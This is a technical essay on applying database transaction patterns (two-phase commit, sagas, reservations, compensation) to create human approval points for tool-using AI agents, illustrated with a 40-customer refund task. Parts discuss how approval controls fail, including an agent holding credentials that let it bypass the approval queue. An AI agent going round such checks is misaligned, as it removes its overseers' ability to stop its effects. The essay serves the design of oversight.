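# Database transaction patterns as approval points for tool-using AI agents

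## Tool-using agents, transactions and the conditions for a real approval point

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop and reading their results. A tool is an ordinary program, such as one that edits files, queries a database or sends email, and a tool call is one request to that program. An effect is any change that a tool call makes outside the agent's context (the text the model reads at each step). Most tools produce their effects as soon as the agent calls them, so a person has little chance to intervene.

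Database engineers dealt with a related problem decades ago. Programs that changed shared records could crash halfway or interfere with one another, so engineers developed the transaction, a group of operations that takes effect as a whole or not at all. Techniques based on transactions can hold changes back, preview them, undo them and hide unfinished work from other people. Researchers have recently begun to apply these techniques to agents. The techniques might also provide an approval point, a moment at which a person can allow or refuse an agent's pending effects. It is less obvious that they can make the person's decision a real one, because their designers were trying to handle crashes and interference between programs, and an agent can do the wrong thing without crashing.

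### How a tool call takes effect

A language model produces only text, and other software has to act on it. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the usual division of labour. The developer's application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, each with a name and a format for its arguments. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and fills in the arguments. The application runs the operation and sends back the output in its next message. The model then requests another tool or finishes.

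There is thus a gap between request and execution in which the application can ask a person for approval, but by default it seldom does. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for running agents' tool calls as transactions, observes that common agent frameworks treat a tool's effect as final when the tool returns. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which presents a similar system, also describes frameworks that check or approve each request as an independent operation, execute it directly and load the result into the agent's memory. Immediate execution has a practical basis, because an agent plans each step from the result of the last one, and a tool that defers its action has no real result to return.

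For some tools, the application cannot intervene between the model's request and its execution. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, and the operation is usually complete by the time the application sees the response. The developer can choose whether to enable these tools but cannot easily require a person to approve each call.

Many applications connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets one party's agent use another party's tools. The July 2026 specification, *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), recommends but does not require that a person always be able to deny a tool call and that the application show the call's inputs before sending them. The protocol does not prescribe a particular form of interaction, and it has no concept of a transaction. To keep a database transaction open across several calls, a server must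 return an identifier, which the model must copy into every later call.

### What a transaction guarantees

Suppose a bank moves 100 euros from Anna's account to Ben's. The program must subtract 100 from one balance and add 100 to the other, and a crash between the two updates would make the money vanish. To prevent this, the program opens a transaction, makes both updates and then commits, which makes the changes permanent and visible. If something goes wrong before the commit, the transaction aborts and the database discards both changes.

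*Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery* (Haerder and Reuter, 1983) used a transfer of this kind to explain four properties, whose initials form the acronym ACID. Atomicity means that both updates happen or neither does. Consistency means that a committed transfer leaves the database in a legal state. For example, the two balances still add up to the same total, and Anna's has not fallen below her limit. Isolation means that no other program sees the state in which the money has left Anna's account but not yet reached Ben's. Durability means that a committed transfer survives any later crash.

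The database can undo a transaction because it keeps a log. In his survey *The Transaction Concept* (1981), the computer scientist Jim Gray lists what a log record contains, including the transaction's name, the object it changed, and the object's old and new values. For the transfer, the log might record that Anna's balance went from 500 to 400 and Ben's from 200 to 300. To abort, the database goes through the transaction's records and restores the old values. After a crash that follows a commit, it uses the new values to repeat any changes that had not yet reached the disk.

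Undoing also depends on isolation. If Ben could spend the 100 euros before the transfer committed, an abort would also have to undo his purchase, which might already have committed. Once the transfer commits, the bank can no longer abort it. It can only run a compensating transaction, a new action that offsets the committed one without erasing it from the record. If the 100 euros went to the wrong Ben, a second transfer returns them, and the account history shows both transfers.

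Paying the wrong Ben also shows the limit of consistency, because a database can check that the sums agree but has no rule about whom Anna meant to pay. Haerder and Reuter treat every committed transaction as correct by definition and leave faulty input to be corrected later. Gray lists "operator cancellation" among the ordinary reasons for an abort, along with insufficient funds and timeouts, so a human refusal fits the original scheme. However, the scheme does not specify how the operator would know when to cancel.

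With agents this gap widens. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, restate the four properties for agents and argue that each becomes harder to keep:

- An agent makes up its workflow as it goes and calls outside services, so a failure can leave half-updated files or a duplicated action in somebody else's system.
- A plan can run without a single error and still be wrong, because the agent picked an unsuitable tool or relied on an observation that was out of date.
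- Agents that work in parallel can disturb one another through shared memory, prompts and tool budgets as well as through data, and often nobody can list the conflicts beforehand.
- The record of what happened lies scattered over conversations, files and external services.

Their version of atomicity promises to roll back or compensate "recoverable" effects, and much depends on how many effects deserve that adjective.

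### Four patterns

Two-phase commit handles a transaction that spans several databases. A coordinator asks each participant to promise that it can commit. It tells them to commit only after all have promised, and aborts the whole transaction if any refuses. Gray compares this to a wedding, in which the minister asks both parties for their consent before pronouncing them married.

A dry run reports what an action would do without doing it. For instance, a deletion script can list the files it would remove. This prediction is reliable only if the real run happens under the same conditions.

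A long job run as one ordinary transaction would keep other work waiting. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) defines a saga as a sequence of smaller transactions that together do the job, commit one by one and can interleave with other work. If they don't all complete, the system runs compensating transactions to amend the ones that did.

Under snapshot isolation, a transaction reads the data as it stood when the transaction began, and it may commit only if no concurrent transaction has already changed the same items. An agent could work in such a transaction for an hour without seeing others' edits, and would learn of a conflict when it tried to commit.

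### Kinds of effect

How much these patterns can do depends on what the agent is changing. Suppose a company has overcharged 40 customers and tells an agent to put it right. The agent has to change 40 rows in the billing database, issue 40 refunds through a payment provider and email the 40 customers. These 120 effects differ a good deal in what happens if they are wrong.

The row changes are reversible under the definition that *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing harmful tool calls, takes from classical planning theory, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of actions leads back to the initial state. The company can restore all 40 rows from the old values in a log. However, the definition covers only the state that somebody thought to include. If a nightly job prints invoices from the changed rows before the company restores them, restoring the database won't recall the invoices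 already in the post.

Refunds are compensable, meaning the company can offset them at some cost. More familiar is the case where a refund compensates for a charge. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* says that a business can cancel a payment for free before it completes, while a later refund may incur a fee and does not return the original processing fees. In the billing task, the agent's action is itself a refund, which is harder to take back. *Can I cancel a refund that was already processed?*, from the payment provider Rebill, explains that nobody can stop a refund after the business confirms it, so the business can only contact the customer and ask for the money. Stripe's *Canceling a refund* describes some refunds that a business can still cancel, including those that go through email, generally until the customer has entered bank details. How easily a business can reverse a mistaken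 refund may therefore depend on the provider, the payment method and how soon someone notices.

The emails are irreversible. A correction adds a second message, but the recipient has still read the first. Gray calls such actions "real", and his examples include cash dispensers.

An agent might also issue the same refund twice. If the connection drops after the provider has issued the 23rd refund but before the confirmation arrives, the agent cannot tell whether to try again. An idempotency key solves this by labelling the request so that the provider can recognise a repeat. According to Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, a payment retried with the same key charges the customer only once. However, Stripe may remove keys once they are at least 24 hours old and then treats a reused key as a new request, so a task that breaks off and resumes two days later could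 refund somebody twice.

Mohammadi and colleagues classify effects by whether they are reversible and whether the system can hold them back until commit. In their example, a travel agent program books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. The email is the only one of these effects that is irreversible, but it is easy to hold back. The system queues it, notifies the agent that it is queued, and sends it on commit. The email is therefore a staged effect, meaning one that the system has recorded but holds back until commit. The system makes the reservations immediately so that the agent gets real confirmations, and cancels them if the transaction aborts, sometimes for a fee.

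| Effect in the billing task | Class | Remedy if it was wrong | How to hold it until commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 changed rows | Reversible | Restore the old values | Keep the transaction open, or work on a copy |
| 40 refunds | Compensable | Cancel where the provider still allows it, or ask the customer to pay back | Keep the requests from reaching the provider |
| 40 emails | Irreversible | Send a correction | Keep them in an outgoing queue |

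In principle, all 120 effects can wait. However, a refund's reference number does not exist until the provider has processed the refund. If each email has to quote that number, the agent must either write the emails with a placeholder or leave them for a later stage.

Someone also has to tell the system which class each effect belongs to, and today's tools carry little of that information. A Model Context Protocol blog post (2026) reviews the four hints that a tool's supplier can attach: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside a closed domain. None of them indicates whether a change can be undone. "Destructive" means the opposite of "additive", so a supplier could honestly mark an email tool as non-destructive because sending an email deletes nothing. The hints are also optional, and a dishonest supplier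 can label a tool that deletes files as read-only. Atomix instead uses a small adapter for each tool to declare the class of its effects, and Atomix's guarantees hold only if those declarations are correct.

### Six conditions for a real decision

A confirmation button is easy to add to any of this, but six conditions determine whether the person who presses it decides anything. These conditions are the criteria for assessing each pattern.

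1. Nothing that matters happens before the decision. If the refunds have gone out by the time the request reaches the finance department, a refusal only starts a clean-up. Changes to a scratch copy of the billing table do no harm.

2. The reviewer sees the effects and not only the agent's description of them. "Corrected the March overcharge for 40 customers" may be an accurate summary of a list in which one customer gets 900 euros instead of 90. The reviewer needs the old and new rows, the amounts with their recipients, and the text of the emails.

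3. What runs is what the reviewer approved. The agent might alter the list afterwards, or the world might change under it. If a colleague refunds three of the customers by hand in the meantime, the approval has become stale: it was given for a state of affairs that no longer exists. Chen and colleagues guard against part of this by tying each approval to one transaction, one action, one destination and one window of time.

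4. Refusal leaves little damage. A reviewer who knows that "no" will leave 20 customers refunded and 20 waiting, or throw away a day's work, has a reason to say "yes" that has nothing to do with the merits.

5. The agent cannot act without the approval. An agent that holds the payment provider's password can go round any queue. Atomix assumes that every call with an effect passes through its adapters, and Cordon blocks operations it cannot mediate or records them as having crossed the boundary.

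6. The reviewer really judges. No protocol can supply this one, though a protocol does settle what reaches the reviewer, how often and in what form.

Meeting one condition can make another harder to meet. Holding every effect until the end helps meet the first condition, but the longer the effects wait, the more likely the approval is to be stale and the more work a refusal discards. How much the person approves at a time therefore matters a good deal.

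### Approving one call or a whole task

Approving single calls is the more familiar design. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a toolkit in which a developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the model requests that tool, the run records an interruption instead of executing the call, and returns a list of pending items and its saved state to the application. The application approves or rejects each item and resumes the same run. The application can store the state, so the decision may come much later. Cloudflare, whose platform hosts agents, lets developers require approval for individual calls or whole workflows, and expects some workflow approvals to wait for months or even years.

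Per-call approval of every effect in the billing task takes 120 requests. Each request specifies the exact customer and amount, but the reviewer cannot tell from any single request whether the list of 40 is right, or whether a refund matches the row that the agent changed for the same customer. If the agent changes the rows first and then issues the refunds, a reviewer who spots a mistake at the 61st request can refuse it, but all 40 rows have already changed and 20 refunds are on their way. The task is left half done even though the system held every call until the reviewer answered.

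Chen and colleagues describe a case in which each tool call looks harmless on its own. An agent investigating an outage reads application logs that contain a secret access key, runs commands to summarise the failures, writes a note and prepares a message for the engineers' channel on Slack, a workplace chat service. Reading the logs is necessary and telling the team is expected, but the secret could pass into the summary and then into the message, possibly in a form that a search for the original key would miss. A reviewer who sees only the Slack call cannot tell where its text came from. Cordon therefore records which results each later step drew on and holds outgoing actions until it can check the task as a whole.

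Approving the whole billing task at once would mean staging all 120 effects and showing them to the reviewer together. The reviewer could then see each refund next to the row it belongs to and more easily spot a customer who appears twice, and a refusal would leave the real database and the customers unaffected. However, the reviewer would have to check one long list, the agent would have to finish its work using provisional results, and everything it read would have more time to go out of date.

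A single approval also doesn't make the task atomic. After the reviewer agrees, the refunds still go to the provider one at a time, and the twelfth may fail after eleven have gone through. Cordon can roll back only the local state it controls. For an external action it has already released, it keeps a record for audit or compensation. Mohammadi and colleagues think no software that sits above the tools can make release across different outside services all-or-nothing.

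Their advice on size falls between the two designs. A transaction should cover the smallest piece of the agent's work whose effects must all happen or not happen at all, which in practice is more than one call but less than a long workflow. In the billing task, that piece is probably one customer's row, refund and email. A reviewer would do better to look at all 40 customers at once, because a mistake in how the agent selected them shows up only across the list. A single approval can therefore cover many transactions, in this case 40, each of which then commits or fails separately.

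## Theory: two-phase commit with a person casting a vote

Two-phase commit collects consent before anything becomes permanent, so a person fits into it quite easily. If the payment provider in the billing task kept its refunds in a database that could join a transaction with the company's own, the 40 changed rows and the 40 refunds would sit on two machines. Either machine could crash at any time, and both would still have to end with the same outcome.

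### The protocol step by step

Mohan, Lindsay and Obermarck (1986), in *Transaction Management in the R\* Distributed Database Management System*, describe the protocol down to each write to disk. R\* was an experimental IBM database whose data lay at several sites. One process, the coordinator, talks to the application and to every participant, and the participants do not talk to one another. When the application asks to commit and nothing fails, the protocol runs as follows:

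1. The coordinator sends every participant a "prepare" message.
2. A participant that can commit writes a prepare record to its log, waits until the record is safely on disk, and only then answers yes. It keeps its locks, which stop other transactions from changing the same rows. A participant that cannot commit answers no, discards its changes and releases its locks at once, because a single no settles the outcome.
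3. If every answer is yes, the coordinator writes a commit record to its own log. The transaction has committed as soon as that record is on disk, although no participant has heard about it yet. If any answer is no, the coordinator writes an abort record instead.
4. The coordinator announces the outcome. Each participant writes it to its log, acknowledges it and releases its locks.

A participant must record its yes vote before sending it. If it sent the vote first and crashed before recording it, it would restart with no trace of the vote and abort its part of the transaction, while the other participants might commit theirs.

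Until it votes, a participant can abort for any reason. After voting yes, it can neither commit nor abort on its own, because the coordinator may already have acted on that vote. In *Nonblocking Commit Protocols*, Skeen (1981) illustrates this with three sites. The third site votes yes, and then the coordinator and the second site both crash. The third site can't tell whether one of them had aborted, or whether the coordinator had decided to commit and the second site had committed just before crashing. Either choice could therefore contradict what another site has done, so the third site has to wait, holding its locks, until one of the others recovers, a situation Skeen calls blocking.

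Skeen also proves that a protocol avoids blocking when it meets two conditions. First, no site may be in a state in which another site could have committed but could also have aborted. Second, no site may commit while another still doesn't know that all the votes were yes. A participant that has voted yes in two-phase commit violates both conditions. Skeen therefore adds a third phase, in which the coordinator announces that all the votes were yes before ordering the commit. However, the proof assumes that the network never fails and that it reports every crashed site reliably.

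*Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) replicates the coordinator instead. Its protocol uses 2F + 1 coordinators and makes progress while F + 1 of them are working, so three coordinators can tolerate the loss of one. With F = 0, it reduces to ordinary two-phase commit. According to *Consus* (2016), Google's Spanner database keeps the ordinary protocol and replicates the participants.

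These remedies deal with machines that stop. Gray and Lamport assume that a process can fail by stopping but never acts incorrectly or forgets its state. A busy reviewer may make the wrong decision or forget an earlier one.

### Where the person goes

ISO/IEC's *The XA Specification* (1996), the standard for connecting a coordinator to databases from different suppliers, says a human user may roll back a transaction in response to a real-world event such as a customer's decision. It does not give that user a vote in the protocol.

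A human reviewer can be added to two-phase commit in two ways. In the first, the approval software joins as another participant. It receives the prepare message, shows the task to the reviewer and returns a yes or a no. Under the existing veto rule, a no aborts the transaction. In the second, the coordinator collects the databases' votes, then asks the reviewer, and writes the commit record only if the reviewer agrees. The second way is allowed because Gray and Lamport let the coordinator abort at any time before it has committed, and their safety rules don't depend on how quickly anyone responds.

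The person's vote differs in kind from the databases' votes, because a database's yes vote means only that it can make the change.

Both designs do well on some of the six conditions. Nothing becomes permanent in either database before the decision, and if the reviewer refuses, only the agent's work is lost. The proposed changes also stay the same while the reviewer reads them. Under the XA standard, a database accepts no further work on its part of a transaction once the commit protocol has begun, so the agent cannot add a 41st refund. The locks keep colleagues from editing the same rows, but they don't cover anything outside the databases, such as a customer phoning in the meantime to say that the original charge was right.

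A prepare message does not describe what the transaction would do, and isolation hides uncommitted changes from everyone outside the transaction, including the reviewer. Postgres Weekly's *Don't Leave Me Hanging* explains that in PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, a prepared transaction no longer belongs to any open session. The approval software therefore has to copy out the old and new rows before it prepares the transaction, and the reviewer has to trust that the copy is accurate.

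The coordinator must also run under an account that the agent cannot use, so that the agent cannot commit by itself. Neither design makes the reviewer review the transaction more carefully.

When the reviewer votes alongside the databases, the prepare messages go out in parallel, so the reviewer may spend ten minutes on a task that the provider's database then rejects. A reviewer who decides last knows that both databases are already prepared to commit. In both designs, approval becomes binding once the commit record is on disk, so a "withdraw my approval" button can work only until then.

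Having the person vote at the same time as the databases does not shorten the time the databases hold their locks, because a database that has voted yes must wait for the slowest voter, who is nearly always the person. The coordinator could instead ask the person first and send the prepare messages afterwards. The changed rows would stay locked while the person decides, since the transaction is still open, but each database could still abort to free them. The drawback is that the person may approve a transaction that never commits.

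### Why silence can count as refusal

A reviewer may never answer, so the coordinator can abort after a fixed time. This is safe because participants commit only after the coordinator sends a commit message, which it does only once its commit record is on disk. If there is no record, no participant can have committed, and all of them can still discard their changes. If the reviewer's yes arrives after the timeout, the software has to report that it came too late.

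The same reasoning applies after a crash. If the coordinator restarts and finds no commit record for a transaction, it aborts the transaction. If a participant later queries the coordinator about a transaction it has no record of, the coordinator replies "abort". Mohan and colleagues call the version of the protocol based on this rule Presumed Abort.

They also consider the opposite default, in which a coordinator with no record of a transaction answers "commit". This would save messages because most transactions do commit, but the naive version is dangerous if the coordinator crashes while collecting votes. When it restarts, it aborts the transaction and forgets it, so a participant that voted yes and then asks for the outcome is told "commit". Their fix is to have the coordinator record the list of participants before it asks for any votes, so that after a crash it can tell them about the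 abort. In an approval system, the naive version would let part of an agent's task go ahead because the approval server had crashed.

An absent coordinator therefore causes more trouble than an absent reviewer. If the reviewer leaves without voting, the databases hold their locks until the timeout. If the coordinator fails after the databases have voted yes, a timeout can't release the locks, because the databases may not commit or abort on their own. Running the coordinator on the reviewer's laptop would be a mistake, since closing the lid could then freeze the company's billing.

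### What thinking time costs

Mohan and colleagues accept blocking because they expect it to be rare and short. They argue that in a well-run system, the commit protocol takes up little of a transaction's total time, and failures are infrequent and brief. That argument no longer holds when a person has to make a decision in the middle of the protocol, because every transaction then spends minutes or hours in a state that was supposed to last an instant.

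The PostgreSQL documentation calls it "unwise to leave transactions in the prepared state for a long time". A prepared transaction keeps all its locks and interferes with VACUUM, the process that reclaims the storage of outdated rows. In extreme cases, the database may shut itself down to avoid running out of transaction numbers. Restarting the server doesn't clear the problem, because prepared transactions are designed to survive a restart.

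Suppose, for a rough estimate, that the billing database holds 20,000 customers and receives 10 updates a second, spread evenly across them. The agent's 40 rows are 0.2% of the total, so requests that need a locked row arrive at 0.02 a second, or one every 50 seconds. If no request is abandoned, the number waiting is the arrival rate multiplied by the time the reviewer takes. The second column of figures is for the case where the agent has also changed a row that every update touches, such as a running total of all money owed.

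| Time until the decision | Requests waiting, only the 40 rows locked | Requests waiting, shared total also locked |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.2 | 100 |
| 10 minutes | 12 | 6,000 |
| 14 hours (overnight) | 1,008 | 504,000 |

A ten-minute approval is a nuisance for a dozen people if only the 40 rows are locked, but even a ten-second one is a problem if the shared row is locked. The total time lost grows faster than the queue, because a longer decision means both more people waiting and a longer wait for each. Twelve requests that wait five minutes on average lose an hour in total. If the decision takes twice as long, 24 requests wait ten minutes on average and lose four hours.

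These figures are simplified and may overstate or understate the harm. Fewer updates arrive at night, and many applications give up on a lock after a few seconds, so some requests the table counts as waiting would have failed instead. But waiting requests can also hold locks that delay others, and they occupy database connections. If the application has 100 connections, requests waiting on the 40 locked rows use them all after about 83 minutes, and then even customers whose rows aren't locked can't get through. PostgreSQL allows ordinary reads of a locked row, so writes are affected first. The experiments address how agents' locks behave in practice.

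### Breaking a stuck transaction by hand

Administrators eventually want to clear the queue of prepared transactions. R\* had a command that let an operator list them and force any of them to commit or abort. Mohan and colleagues warn that misuse could leave one part of a transaction committed and the rest aborted. If only the network link has failed, they suggest that the operator telephone the coordinator's site, find out whether the coordinator decided to commit or abort, and force the same outcome.

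In XA systems, manually forcing a prepared part of a transaction to finish is called a "heuristic decision", as Progress' *Understanding Heuristic Completion* explains for one such database. Software can make these decisions too. According to Red Hat's *Non-Atomic Transactions and Heuristic Outcomes*, some applications cannot tolerate indefinite blocking, so a prepared participant may choose an outcome by itself, provided it records the choice. This does no harm if the coordinator later decides the same way. If the coordinator decides the other way, some servers will have committed the transaction and another will have rolled it back, according to HCL Software's *Independent actions that result in heuristic decisions*. The protocol cannot repair this, so somebody has to reconcile the data by hand.

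This could easily happen overnight in the billing task. The agent finishes at six in the evening and both databases vote yes, but the reviewer has left. At seven the next morning, an administrator finds more than 900 requests waiting and rolls back the company's part of the transaction. At eight, the reviewer arrives, reads the list carefully and approves it. The coordinator writes its commit record, and the provider's database pays out 40 refunds. The customers have their money, but the company's records still show the overcharges, so the next agent asked to fix overcharges may well refund them again.

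Both people made reasonable decisions. The administrator was deciding about a queue and may not have known what the refunds were for. A shorter timeout at the coordinator would have prevented the problem, but the agent would have had to prepare the task again in the morning.

### Services that cannot prepare

So far this section has treated the payment provider as a cooperative database, which most real providers are not. The XA standard requires every component under transaction control to be able to undo its work whenever the transaction rolls back. Two-phase commit also requires each component to promise that it will commit if told to, and to keep that promise through a crash. A typical refund interface has only one request, which issues the refund. A mail server starts delivering a message once it accepts it, and has no reply that means "I can deliver this if you tell me to later". *A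 Survey of RESTful Transaction Models*, by Mihindukulasooriya, García-Castro and colleagues, lists the lack of standard transaction support among the main drawbacks of REST, the usual style of web interface.

Software on the agent's side cannot make up for services that offer only "do it now". If a task needs two such services, the caller has to use one of them first. If the second then refuses, the caller must undo what the first has done, and the first may not allow that. Asking the second service beforehand whether it would accept does not help, because its answer may no longer hold a moment later. The caller needs a binding promise to accept, which only the service itself can give.

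If a request fails for a temporary technical reason, the caller can retry it until it works, using idempotency keys to prevent duplicates. But retrying doesn't help when a request fails permanently, for example because a flight is full. This is why Mohammadi and colleagues have to allow for partial commits.

A transaction can include one service that cannot prepare. The coordinator prepares everything else, calls that service last and treats its success as the decision to commit. This works for only one such service, because two cannot both go last.

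### Reservations that expire

Some businesses offer something close to a prepare step. When a hotel or petrol station authorises a card, the customer's bank sets the amount aside without paying it. The business later captures some or all of the money, or lets the authorisation lapse. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, Jim Gray likened debiting a card in an online purchase to a small two-phase commit. A reviewer could check a charge between authorisation and capture. But the billing task is a refund, and a business usually can't place a similar hold for a refund.

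*Atomic Distributed Transactions* (Pardon and Pautasso, 2014) turns reservations into a general design called Try-Confirm/Cancel. For example, a traveller needs two connecting flights on different airlines and wants both or neither. The program first asks each airline to reserve a seat, and each returns a link for the reservation and an expiry time. Once both reservations exist, a coordinator sends a confirmation to each link, repeating it if the connection fails. If the second airline has no seats, the program cancels the first reservation. It could also do nothing, because an airline releases the seat if it receives no confirmation by the expiry time.

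A person can make the final decision here too. *The Atomic Web Browser*, by Pautasso and Babazadeh, describes a browser in which the user makes reservations on several sites and then indicates that everything is complete, and the browser confirms them all. An agent could make the reservations and leave that last signal to a reviewer.

In two-phase commit, a prepared database must wait until the reviewer decides, and so must everyone who needs the rows it has locked. Under Try-Confirm/Cancel, an airline waits only until the reservation expires, after which the reviewer can no longer approve it. The reviewer must therefore decide before the earliest expiry among all the reservations, leaving enough time to confirm them. If one service holds reservations for 15 minutes, an overnight approval is impossible, although Pardon and Pautasso suggest that a service might grant more time for a fee.

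Silence still counts as refusal, and each service now enforces this without hearing from the coordinator. Problems can still arise at confirmation if reservations expire. If all of them expire before the confirmations arrive, nothing is booked, so the result is still all-or-nothing. But if one service confirms just before its deadline and another has already cancelled, the traveller is left with only part of the journey, and a person has to sort it out. The coordinator can reduce this risk by not starting confirmation when any reservation is close to expiring. The design also gives up isolation, so other customers can see that a seat is unavailable before anyone has bought it. It works only with services whose owners have built in support for it.

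### The billing task with real services

Two-phase commit stops at the first step with the provider's actual refund interface and an ordinary mail server, because only the company's database can answer the prepare message. An adapter could answer yes on the provider's behalf, but it could not guarantee the refund. The refund might still fail because the customer has closed the card or the company's balance with the provider is too low.

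The company can make the decision to act atomic. The agent writes the 40 row changes, the 40 refund requests and the 40 emails into a list of pending work in the company's own database, without changing the live rows. After the reviewer reads and approves the list, one short transaction marks all 120 entries as approved. No rows stay locked during the review. A separate program then goes through the customers one at a time. For each customer, it checks that the row still matches what the reviewer saw, opens a transaction, changes the row, puts the email in the outgoing queue, and requests the refund as the last step before committing. If the program crashes between the refund and the commit, it repeats the request with the same idempotency key, and the response shows that the refund has already been made.

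This keeps each customer's row, refund and email together, except in the rare cases when a key has expired or an email bounces. The 40 customers still succeed or fail separately, so if a reviewer notices a mistake in the list halfway through, stopping the program protects only the customers it has not yet reached.

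## Theory: sagas and the limits of compensation

A list of pending work suits the billing task because the agent can write down all 120 changes without making any of them. Other tasks don't allow this. An agent that books a trip may need a confirmed flight before it can choose a hotel, and the airline won't keep a transaction open while the agent looks. In 1981, Gray approached this problem by sorting actions by what a system can do about them afterwards.

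Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, do not need to be undone. The system can undo a protected action, such as an ordinary database update, and must do so if the transaction aborts. Real actions cannot be undone, and Gray's examples include dispensing cash and moving an aeroplane's wings.

Real actions, such as dispensing cash, have to wait until the transaction commits. When a program requests one, the system only records it in the log. After the commit, the recovery software goes through the log and performs the actions. Each entry has an identifier, such as a sequence number, so the software can discard repeats if a crash forces it to start the list again. If the transaction aborts, none of the actions are performed. Holding an agent's emails until a reviewer approves them follows the same scheme, with the reviewer's approval added to the conditions for commit.

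Gray's example of a task that doesn't fit in a single transaction is a travel agency that books flights, cars and hotels. The customer sees one transaction, but the airline has already committed the seat as a complete transaction of its own. If the customer cancels the trip, the agency can't abort the bookings and must run a compensating transaction with each company. Gray suggests that every completed booking should return the name and details of the transaction that would reverse it. The agency's system would keep these in a log that its users can read, so a reviewer could see which compensating transactions a refusal would trigger. If all else fails, the compensating transaction might send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

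### The saga guarantee

Garcia-Molina and Salem's saga turns this idea into a rule, and Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992), in *ACTA*, define it formally. In the simplest case, the transactions T1 to Tn run in order, and each one except the last has a compensating transaction, C1 to Cn−1. The system guarantees one of two outcomes:

- **The saga commits:** T1, T2, ..., Tn.
- **The saga aborts after step j:** T1, ..., Tj, Cj, ..., C1, where j is less than n.

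The compensations run in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one. The last transaction, Tn, needs no compensation because its commit completes the saga. A reviewer can therefore refuse only before Tn commits.

Each transaction commits and releases its locks as soon as it finishes, so the saga needs no prepare phase and no database waits for the reviewer. If the billing task ran as a saga, the overnight queue of about a thousand blocked requests would not form.

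Sagas give up isolation, so other programs can see the results of a saga that later aborts. Suppose the agent lowers a customer's debt at 10:00, and at 10:05 a credit-control program reads the new figure and lifts a block on the customer's orders. At 10:30, the reviewer rejects the change. The compensation restores the debt, but by then the warehouse may have shipped an order it should have held.

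The guarantee also depends on every compensation succeeding. In Chrysanthis and Ramamritham's definition, once a saga aborts, the compensation for every committed step has to commit. arc42's *saga pattern*, a reference page for software architects, treats a failed compensation as a normal hazard. The coordinator retries it, and if it fails permanently, an operator has to step in. A step can also time out and then succeed after the system has compensated for it. For example, the agent's software might give up on a slow refund after one minute and restore the customer's row, but the refund goes through a minute later. The customer then has the money, and the company's records show no refund.

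### Why a compensation is not an inverse

A compensating transaction undoes a step semantically, but may not restore the earlier data. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a guide for developers, makes the same distinction and adds that the compensation logic depends on the application and is hard to generalise.

Restoring the old value and reversing the change give different results once somebody else has changed the data. Suppose a customer owes 500 euros and the agent reduces the debt by 90, to 410. The customer then pays 100, which leaves 310. If the reviewer refuses the correction and the system restores the old value of 500, the payment is lost. Adding 90 gives the right answer, 400. Gray recommends this method, in which the log records the size of the change instead of the old and new values. It works for sums because additions and subtractions give the same result in any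 order, but Gray says that no one knows how far it can be generalised. If an agent changes a postal address and a colleague then corrects the house number, subtraction cannot undo the agent's change.

Theory offers no standard way to decide when a compensation is good enough. *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, a survey of the field, found many competing formalisms and no accepted one. Someone who knows the business therefore has to write each tool's compensation, or the agent has to improvise one. Researchers have begun to test how well agents can do this.

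### The point of no return

Many tasks include steps with no dependable compensation, and researchers who worked on transactions across independent databases looked for a safe order in which to run them. Mehrotra, Rastogi and colleagues (1992), in *A transaction model for multidatabase systems*, combined steps that the system can compensate with steps that it can retry. Zhang, Nodine and Bhargava (2001), in *Global Scheduling for Flexible Transactions in Heterogeneous Distributed Database Systems*, use three classes:

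- A **compensatable** step has a compensating transaction that will succeed if the system keeps trying.
- A **retriable** step will itself succeed after a finite number of attempts.
- A **pivot** is neither. Their example is a non-refundable plane ticket, which the traveller can't return and which may never become available.

Compensatable steps must commit first, then the pivot, then the retriable steps. Until the pivot commits, the system can undo the task by compensating for the committed steps. Afterwards it can't, but retrying the remaining steps will eventually complete the task. If a step that might fail permanently came after the pivot, the task could get stuck, with no way to finish it or undo it. The basic model allows at most one pivot for the same reason.

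Whether a step is compensatable depends on what other people can do before the compensation runs. Zhang and colleagues consider a transfer of 100 dollars between accounts at two banks. The withdrawal is compensatable because the bank can put the money back, but the deposit is not, because the recipient may spend the money first and the account cannot go below zero. The deposit is retriable, however, since a bank account usually has no upper limit, so the withdrawal should come first.

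A refund resembles that deposit, because the customer may have spent the money by the time the company wants it back. It isn't reliably retriable either, since a closed card may reject every attempt. The refund is therefore the pivot in the billing task, even though the company can sometimes recover the money. For each customer, the agent's software should change the row, issue the refund and then send the email, which it can retry until the mail server accepts it. Sending the email first would be what arc42 calls a sequencing error, because if the refund then failed, the email would already have told the customer to expect the money.

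### Where the approval belongs

Given this order, the approval should go immediately before the pivot. A reviewer who decides earlier has fewer real results to look at, because some of the compensatable steps have not yet run. After the pivot, a refusal cannot stop the refund and can only leave the task incomplete. If each email needed separate approval after the refunds, the reviewer could only approve it or leave a refunded customer uninformed.

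The reviewer still needs to see the text of the emails, so the agent should write them before the refunds, with placeholders that ordinary software fills in later.

Each of the 40 refunds in the billing task is a pivot, and a single saga cannot contain 40 pivots. The task therefore needs 40 sagas, with one approval covering all of them before the first refund. The order of steps would let the agent change all 40 live rows before the review, but no step in this task depends on changing them early, and the agent would have to run 40 compensations if the reviewer refused. In general, an agent should run a compensatable step before approval only when it needs the result to continue, as with the confirmed flight.

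Steps that run early can also make refusal costly. If cancelling a booked trip would cost 150 euros, a reviewer with mild doubts may approve it to avoid the fee. The agent can reduce this pressure by making bookings with free cancellation first and those with a cancellation fee last.

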